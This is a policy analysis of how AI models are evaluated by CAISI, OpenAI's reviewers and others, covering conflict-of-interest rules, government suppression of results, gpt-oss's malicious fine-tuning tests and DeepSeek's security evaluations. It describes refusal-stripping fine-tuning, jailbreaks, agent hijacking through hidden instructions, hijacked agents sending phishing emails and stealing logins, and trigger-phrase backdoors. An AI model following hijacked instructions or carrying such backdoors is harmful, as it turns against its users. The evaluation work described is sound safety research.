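| Recusal | Staff normally stay out of a matter if a party to it employed them in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part | A former Anthropic employee can test Anthropic's open competitors |
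| Divestment | Staff who own something that a matter would directly affect must sell it, stand aside or get a waiver; a spouse's holdings count too | Selling shares doesn't change friendships or beliefs |
| Cooling-off | Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving | They can usually take a job at a laboratory immediately |

The divestment rule is fairly strict. If Holden Karnofsky were a federal employee, he could not work on a test of Anthropic's models without a waiver while his wife held Anthropic shares. The rule can also cover shares in a competitor if the decision would directly affect the competitor's value. That makes it more useful to open-weight developers than the recusal rule, which mainly concerns the companies taking part in the matter.

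Suppose CAISI had 20 testers, including four each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and half of each group had left their former employer within the past year. The recusal rule would remove two people from a test of an OpenAI model but nobody from a test of a Moonshot AI model, even though 12 of the 20 used to work for Moonshot's competitors. A rule that also excluded anyone who had left a direct competitor within the year would remove six and leave 14. A permanent ban on former laboratory staff would leave only eight for every test. Extending recusal to competitors would therefore address much of the open developers' complaint while removing far fewer testers than a ban.

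Recusal would have been harder for Burns than for an ordinary tester, because a director sets priorities for the whole institute. But the government could have dealt with a conflict of interest without removing him. Anthropic is only one of at least five large companies that CAISI works with, and a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models for a year.

The weakest of the three rules covers jobs taken after leaving the government. Bank supervision is stricter: a federal examiner who recently led the examination of a bank can't accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. A similar rule for CAISI would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make recruitment harder when laboratories pay several times a government salary. California's legislators faced the same choice with AB 1405 and dropped their 12-month ban.

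None of these rules covers a tester's beliefs, which were reportedly what worried the NIST staff about Christiano. A law covering beliefs would be dangerous, because officials would have to ask applicants for their opinions on AI risk, and the next administration could ask the same question and want the opposite answer. It would be safer to use mixed teams. CAISI could let someone worried about AI risk and someone sceptical of it design a test together and commit in advance to what each result would mean, much as 1a3orn proposed for biosecurity researchers.

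### The executive order and the instruction to stop publishing

CAISI's control over its own results was already uncertain before the summer. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before deploying them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the details had disappeared from the department's website by the following Monday. The link later redirected to CAISI's site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that neither the department nor the White House immediately answered when Reuters asked why the details had disappeared.

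On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and gave the main role to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center points out that Commerce, CAISI's parent department, got only a consultative role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the new assessments may build on evaluations CAISI has already done. If so, CAISI's work would still be used, but in a process that other agencies run and outsiders can't see.

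A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

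There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a certain kind of system could help attackers before anyone had fixed the weakness. That justifies withholding the working attack or delaying the report until a patch is ready, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding the number of tasks the model completed, how long the testers spent on it, or how an older model did on the same tasks. Open-source advocates need those details to judge marginal risk.

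Secrecy also does more harm as the systems being tested become more complicated. Sayash Kapoor, first author on the marginal risk framework, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only an AI agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result and still make a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who sees every step will notice it. Outsiders would therefore learn very little from being told only that an agent passed or failed a government test, even if they trusted the government.

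On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the reported pause. His letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that laboratories had come to trust NIST's team.

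Budd also valued CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. Both evaluations he cited concerned DeepSeek. His letter is good evidence that support for publication is bipartisan, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a neutral tester. A senator who values reports because they steer customers away from Chinese platforms might be less keen to see one published that finds a Chinese open model safe.

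### Why evaluations still appeared in July

CAISI published further evaluations in July, which seems to contradict the reported pause. Khanna's letter of 13 August helps to explain this, because his complaint was narrower than Budd's and concerned what CAISI was leaving out of the work it still published. He asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) says that this material was missing from CAISI's latest work.

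The Associated Press similarly reports that the August questions were about why CAISI had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain" AI systems performed. By 8 November it was reporting more broadly that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The reports are consistent if the June instruction was a partial or temporary pause that allowed some evaluations to be published in July, and if publication later stopped. Officials may also have exempted Chinese models from the start. The government has apparently not released the instruction, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

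A selective pause in publication would be worse for open-source advocates than a complete one. Suppose CAISI tested five Chinese open-weight models and five American closed ones, and found serious weaknesses in two of each. If it published only the Chinese results, the public would learn that 40% of the open models had serious weaknesses but nothing about the closed ones. People would wrongly conclude that the open models were worse, even though every published figure was correct.

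Some of this imbalance can be explained without a political motive. Like METR, CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test closed models but not open ones, and companies may insist on confidentiality. Tests of closed models can still be published, as in late 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart released joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An advocate could fairly ask CAISI to list every model it has tested, even when it can't release the findings, so that readers would know which results were missing.

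### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI, so the account remains unconfirmed, although it fits the events of the summer.

A president has always been able to give CAISI orders through the Commerce Secretary. Under an informal arrangement, a White House aide who wants a report softened can also call the testers directly, and there may be no one to object and no record of the request. If the aide has to go through Lutnick and Raman, either of them can object, and Congress can later ask them what happened. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the government might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry.

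Events in June showed that test results could matter little to government decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. According to the Brennan Center, it acted before the new testing process could have started, and apparently because another company had warned about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the order and then discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. Fall held technical meetings in Washington. The government later lifted the restrictions. It could not have restricted access this way to a model whose weights were already public.

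People outside the government can also influence these decisions. The Brennan Center cites reports that the investor David Sacks, who had already left his job as White House AI czar, helped persuade Trump to delay the June order. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. The Brennan Center adds that some AI developers had donated to Trump or to projects connected to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Moving the testers closer to the White House would also expose them more to the closed companies' lobbyists, who already worry Nathan Lambert.

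Political control could nevertheless favour some open models. Cairncross, who helped stop CAISI from publishing, has also spoken in favour of spreading American open-source AI. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, came to the government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in both OpenAI and the open-weight developer Mistral. Such officials might want lenient assessments of American open models.

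American open-weight developers might welcome that leniency, but it would help them little if something went wrong. A favourable report from a politically controlled tester wouldn't convince anyone who doubted the model's safety. The next administration could also cite it as a precedent for ordering an unfavourable one.

### The case for being close to power

Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Technical staff with no connection to that group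 may find that nobody with authority reads their work.

The group may also need testers. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says that the government is considering how to verify companies' safety claims itself, instead of just waiting for companies to report that they have done the work. CAISI is the obvious place to do that. Britain also offers some support for the argument. UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister, and it has been much better funded than CAISI ever since.

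Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief on the task force turns model safety into a national security matter, which officials then treat as a reason for secrecy and executive discretion. CAISI might gain influence inside the government but lose the public record that lets outsiders check it. That could be a good trade for a body that advises a president, but it would be a poor one for a body whose verdicts open-source developers are supposed to accept.

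CAISI needs money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In March 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to the same amount to set up the institute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, and Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

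If a skilled tester costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for about 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. At list price, the model access that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents would cost 4% of CAISI's annual budget. An organization with this little money depends on the laboratories for free access, borrowed expertise or both. It may also spend too little on elicitation, especially for the older models it should compare with a new one.

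OpenAI has joined the calls for more money and support for CAISI. It has an ordinary reason to want competent officials in charge of testing, having watched the government restrict a rival's models with hardly any warning. A suspicious open-source advocate might also think that OpenAI, as a closed laboratory, is trying to strengthen a body that could later restrict its free competitors. OpenAI's support shows that it expects to do reasonably well under CAISI, but is weak evidence of how open developers would do.

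Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing is unclear if the government encourages laboratories to hire their own outside evaluators. One possible answer is that laboratories can't dismiss CAISI the way they can dismiss evaluators they hire. This advantage is currently limited because a laboratory can still decline to hand over its next model.

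### Putting CAISI into law

Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so an administration can rename or redirect it at will. Obernolte wants to make it a permanent part of NIST. In January 2026 he told a House hearing that the forthcoming Great American AI Act would formalise it, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. The same draft bill would have the federal government license private verification organisations.

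A permanent place in NIST would protect CAISI from abolition but not from most of what happened in 2026. Its director would still work for the Commerce Secretary, and officials could still tell it not to publish. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models. The authority it envisions might also license models, and advocates such as Jeremy Howard would object to the licensing.

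Congress could try to protect the director from dismissal, for instance with a fixed term, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do this in recent years, so such a clause might not survive a legal challenge. A rule letting the director publish without approval would be less vulnerable to one. The Energy Information Administration, which produces the US government's energy statistics, already has such a rule. It is part of the Energy Department, but by law its head can publish its statistical and forecasting reports without any other official approving their substance. Congress could give CAISI the same rule, with an exception for details that would help an attacker and a deadline for releasing everything else.

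Such a rule wouldn't stop a president from punishing officials who report bad news. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. Because the figures were public, economists outside the government could examine them and say whether they thought she had done her job properly. When CAISI holds back an evaluation, nobody outside the government can judge its staff's work in this way.

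## Outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff tested the model for dangerous capabilities, three outside reviewers commented on the method, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. The company published detailed results, and METR later published its own account of the review.

Open-source advocates tend to fear testers who exaggerate danger. OpenAI instead had an incentive to understate it, because it had promised a strong open model and a high risk score would have hindered the launch. People who worry about open release therefore had the most reason to want outsiders involved.

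### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Those figures are little help in predicting what attackers can do, because an attacker can change the model first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who all worked at OpenAI, tried to measure how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss.

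OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. Testers train the model until it stops refusing requests, then train it to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field. They give it suitable tools, such as a web browser, and test its capabilities. The company made one version for biology and another for cyberattack, and kept the weights of both private.

The first step greatly raised the model's score on a set of long-answer questions about creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. With its refusals removed and a browser added, it scored about 67%, and further training in biology raised that to 71.5%. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

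A worst-case estimate depends on how capable an attacker the testers assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with expertise in machine learning, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They admit that they may have underestimated what such an attacker could do. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, and other researchers have built more elaborate tools for AI agents.

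They compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and for the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They lacked the capacity to fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way, which made the comparison harsher on gpt-oss.

### The scores in biology and cyberattack

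The biology results depended heavily on troubleshooting, which means working out how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. ProtocolQA tests this with published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

| | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning | 28.2% | 25.7% |
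| o3 (closed) | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 Thinking (open) | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Expert standard | 54% | 36.4% |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat every open model on both tests but fell well short of o3 and the experts. It did better on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up from colleagues or practice. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 on these questions by one point, but their chart shows o3 ahead by 76.9% to 75.7%. The difference is too small to affect their conclusion.

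SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The researchers tested cyberattack skills with capture-the-flag contests, in which a player must break into a program to retrieve hidden text. On the professional-level contests, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, according to the model card, OpenAI's description of gpt-oss and its safety tests. The researchers also built five simulated networks for models to attack from start to finish, and no model completed any of them without hints.

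Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's hacking only slightly. The original model never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level contest to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer, but probably not for someone trying to go unnoticed inside a live network.

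These results provide little evidence about the hacking ability of 2026 models. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might become dangerous enough to cross OpenAI's threshold.

### How OpenAI got from the scores to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on catastrophic risk, defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

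OpenAI then asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before its worst-case fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and considered the marginal risk small.

The argument from o3 depends on the judgment that o3 itself was below High, which was a close call. According to METR (2025), o3 had beaten the expert standard in all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Someone who thought ProtocolQA a poor test of what a weapon-maker needs could have judged o3 to be High, and OpenAI could then not have cleared gpt-oss by showing that it scored lower than o3.

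### What the reviewers saw and what OpenAI changed

The three reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how well AI agents exploit software flaws. Some of SecureBio's researchers had worked on the 2023 Llama 2 study, which argued that releasing the weights of stronger models would be dangerous. Two years later, SecureBio's test results helped OpenAI argue for releasing gpt-oss, which is weak evidence against the idea that SecureBio only produces alarming findings.

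The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and results from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss after receiving their comments, so at this stage they were reviewing a trial run on o4-mini. Only SecureBio is known to have also tested gpt-oss.

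Neither OpenAI's nor METR's description of the review mentions payment. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it presumably received no fee. Whether OpenAI paid SecureBio or Kang does not appear to be public.

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR submitted 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted 9 of those as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The counts of urgent recommendations also conflict. METR marked 6 as urgent, which leaves 6 for SecureBio and Kang, who submitted only 5 recommendations between them. OpenAI may have split some items or classified them differently. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI described the three urgent recommendations it declined but not the other eight it declined.

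Some of the changes were substantial and made the worst-case estimate more convincing. OpenAI gave the model more practice at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill. It added a troubleshooting test whose questions were not already online and replaced an outdated virology test. It also reported more clearly whether a model had failed because it refused or because it couldn't do the task.

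One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. A reviewer also asked OpenAI to use a technique in every evaluation that picks the best of several attempts, but OpenAI expected this to add little.

The third concerned people who already use a closed model. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate how much gpt-oss would help them by answering questions that the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless-looking questions in most of its tests, so the estimate would reveal little about real attacks. That reply is technically fair, but the question is central to marginal risk, and settling it would have required better tests.

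### What METR could and could not confirm

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that external experts had reviewed its methodology. This is accurate, but a reader could easily think the experts had approved the release. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights or try to assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the evaluations, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. It also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the hypothetical one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but its release could give others access to a more dangerous model.

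After reading the published paper, METR confirmed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent recommendations, and counted five as implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High. OpenAI had not published any, and described the decision as a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors.

When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning criteria fixed before the tests. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR could still say that OpenAI had improved its tests, but without these details it could not check whether the company had applied its thresholds to the results or moved them after seeing the scores.

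METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared in October 2025, about eleven weeks after the release. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions and led to only one material edit. METR's discussion of the missing criteria had mentioned differences between the draft and published papers, and OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove this. The edit is small, but it concerns the point METR was least satisfied with, and readers can't tell what changed.

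Outsiders can test gpt-oss themselves, but repeating the worst-case fine-tuning is harder. OpenAI used its private training system, and few university groups or nonprofits have as large a budget as the imagined attacker. Outsiders could still disprove OpenAI's conclusion by making a version of gpt-oss that performs much better than OpenAI's fine-tuned version. If they tried and failed, it might only mean that they had spent less than OpenAI.

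### Whether open models must stay behind

Brooks objected to the release from the other side in an essay published the same month. OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems. Brooks saw the companies converging on a rule that only models behind the frontier may be open.

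The newest models always carry the least familiar risks. If unfamiliarity is reason enough to withhold weights, open models can never catch up, because by the time people understand one generation, the closed laboratories will have moved on to the next. Businesses and public agencies would then depend on a few companies for technology they can't inspect or adapt. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that less restrictive measures, such as screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, can't reduce.

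Brooks does not reject outside assessors and, if necessary, would require developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document how they reached their decision. Assessors would inform the decision but could not veto it, so gpt-oss would have come fairly close to meeting these terms.

Brooks is partly right about the effect of OpenAI's reasoning. The comparison with o3 required gpt-oss only to stay below High, not to be worse than every closed model. But OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. An open model with the same biological ability would also have crossed the threshold, without a closed laboratory's control over its users. Once the best closed models are above a danger threshold, open models that must stay below it will trail them in that field for as long as the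 threshold stays the same.

A developer might escape this by making a model that is excellent at everything except dangerous biology. During the 2023 dispute, 1a3orn had hoped that developers could leave virology out of the training data. OpenAI's experience is mildly discouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. Stricter filtering might still work, since much of the data from those sources remained.

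The other reply to Brooks is that OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. This is a test of marginal risk, in which the capabilities of closed models don't matter. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as GPT-5, an American developer could publish one too, because those capabilities would already be available to everyone. The boldest publisher could then determine how fast open models approached the closed frontier.

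That should satisfy an advocate who mainly wants good open models to exist. It offers less to someone who wants careful developers to lead, since a company that strictly follows the rule can match other open models but can't get far ahead of them until a less careful developer does so first. Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk, because a series of small increases could bring open models to High. gpt-oss passed both tests, so the release didn't show which would take priority if a model passed only one.

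### How the baseline changes the verdict

The marginal test still requires someone to choose the comparison models, and OpenAI changed its choice during the review. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. It added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking after they were released partway through the review. SecureBio had already finished its tests, so it never compared gpt-oss with either.

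The effect is easy to see in the tacit-knowledge results, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7%. Suppose a rule blocked any model that beat the baseline by more than 5 points. OpenAI had no such rule, but its scores would have produced these verdicts:

| Baseline | Baseline score | gpt-oss's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, the original open comparison | 68.7% | 7.0 points | Block |
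| Kimi K2, added partway through | 74.6% | 1.1 points | Release |
| o3, closed | 76.9% | −1.2 points | Release |
| An expert who outscores 80% of the others | 63% | 12.7 points | Block |
| The answers most experts agreed on | 80% | −4.3 points | Release |

gpt-oss is the same in every row. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K2 was enough to change the result from "block" to "release". OpenAI was right to include the newer models, because attackers could download them too. But a developer that benefits from comparing later could also be tempted to wait, or to search for the one rival that makes its own model look ordinary.

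The choice of test also matters. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss led the best of the three open models by 7.3 points even after the newer models were released, so the same rule would have blocked its release. OpenAI's conclusion that similar models existed on "most evaluations" allows for this exception, but someone who thought troubleshooting was the main obstacle for a novice could reasonably have given it more weight than the other results.

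Part of gpt-oss's lead came from extra training and a browser, which the Chinese models didn't have. On tacit knowledge, the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser scored 68.0%, slightly below DeepSeek's 68.7%. Comparing the ordinary versions is fairer to gpt-oss, but it leaves out the worst case that the fine-tuning was supposed to estimate. Fine-tuning every model equally would be both fair and cautious, but it would cost several times as much.

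An assessor could avoid much of this trouble by announcing, before seeing any scores, the baseline models, the tests, the permitted lead and a cutoff date for counting new rival models. OpenAI does not appear to have published how large a lead over other open models it would have considered significant.

### Meta's Muse Glimmer

A year after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Meta returned to open releases, having concentrated on closed models for a time. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta had trained it largely on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark model.

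The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta said it had evaluated the model against its own safety framework for open weights. Nobody appears to have published an outside review of the release. No American law required one, since Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028.

Meta compared Muse Glimmer with other open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. The benchmarks covered skills such as coding and using tools. They show that people could already download broadly similar models, which makes a large marginal risk less likely, but they don't measure what someone could do with Muse Glimmer after worst-case fine-tuning in biology or hacking.

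The lack of a review matters less for a small model than for a leading one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced at the same time that the company would soon release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its latest foundation model. An outside review of that model would be much more useful, and would have to come before the release to affect the decision.

Assessors have meanwhile gained more independence in testing some closed models. SecureBio published its own report on a later OpenAI model, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's abilities but SecureBio kept control of its methods. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had summarised SecureBio's findings itself.

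## The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek models

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, it compared the model with DeepSeek's R1-0528. On 30 September 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, CAISI published tests of both models and five others. CAISI was advising businesses, agencies and lawmakers on whether to use the models. It had no release to approve or block, because DeepSeek's weights were already public. The Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American AI.

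### What CAISI tested in 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than use the company's online service, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

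The security tests covered jailbreaking and agent hijacking. In jailbreaking, a user tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
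| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (V3.1) | 63% (GPT-5), 67% (Opus 4) |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers repeating misleading Communist Party claims, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| The same, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In one set of tests, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

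DeepSeek did much better against the American open model than against the closed ones. In scores that CAISI published that December, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, a much smaller model, on six of eight capability benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests. Howard Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" therefore rested mainly on comparisons with closed models. A low hacking score is a weakness only in a contest between national industries, and is mildly good news for someone deciding whether open weights are dangerous.

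Lawmakers soon cited the evaluations. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik, who had defended Paul Christiano's appointment the year before, told Axios that the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids".

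### Hartford's objection

Eric Hartford publishes Dolphin, a series of open models without the usual refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that CAISI had found no malicious code, backdoor or data theft, yet the government presented the results as a national security warning.

Hartford distinguishes three ways of using DeepSeek. People who use DeepSeek's app send their prompts to servers in China, which he accepts is a real concern. People who run the weights on their own machines send nothing to anyone, and people who use another company's servers have to trust that company. He accuses CAISI of deliberately blurring these cases, and invites readers to run the model with a network monitor and see that it sends no data.

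NIST's announcement attributes the risk to weak security and censorship. It doesn't allege spying, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek, so Hartford is partly answering rumours that spread online after the report came out. His criticism of the presentation is stronger. CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI", as South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted, and Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Someone who read only those phrases could easily conclude that the weights contained spyware.

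The network monitor would show less than Hartford suggests. A model alone is a file of numbers that can't send anything, but an agent has tools that can. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents stole login details, and an agent on an office computer could do the same without DeepSeek's help. A monitor also wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights, such as a trained tendency to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. NIST now lists searching for such backdoors among CAISI's duties. CAISI reported none, but this is only slightly reassuring because they are hard to find.

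Some of Hartford's other complaints are wrong or overstated. He writes that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but CAISI included gpt-oss. He also says CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison, but Daily Security Review reports that CAISI explained why it paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the comparison's limits. Still, having only one American open model makes it hard to tell whether a weakness comes from being Chinese or from being open, and adding Llama or Mistral would have helped.

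Later evidence suggests that DeepSeek's nationality did not cause its models' vulnerability to hijacking. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, against 31 publicly available hijacking attacks. None worked, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), although the model resisted CAISI's automatically developed attacks less well than American closed models did. This fits Hartford's explanation that DeepSeek had spent less on safety training.

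The jailbreak result is useful to a company that wants to offer its customers a chatbot. It reveals little about misuse by criminals, who can remove an open model's refusals altogether, as CAISI acknowledges in the GLM-5.2 report.

Hartford also objects that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. CAISI did ask American models its 190 political questions, but the questions were all about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In its AI Action Plan, which Khanna quotes, the administration had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A neutral test would ask every model questions that embarrass several governments.

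### Testing rivals and promoting American industry

NIST gives CAISI the job of assessing foreign models and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISI is also supposed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. It can still measure accurately, but these duties give it a reason to emphasise some results over others, so its descriptions of the results deserve less trust than the scores themselves.

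Patriotic bias could hurt American open-weight developers. In the invented case of the 300 volunteers, 37 out of 100 novices succeeded with the older open model and 40 out of 100 with the new one. If the older model were Chinese and CAISI reported only 30 successes to make Chinese AI look weak, the new American model would appear to add 10 successes instead of 3. A standard based on marginal risk might then block its release.

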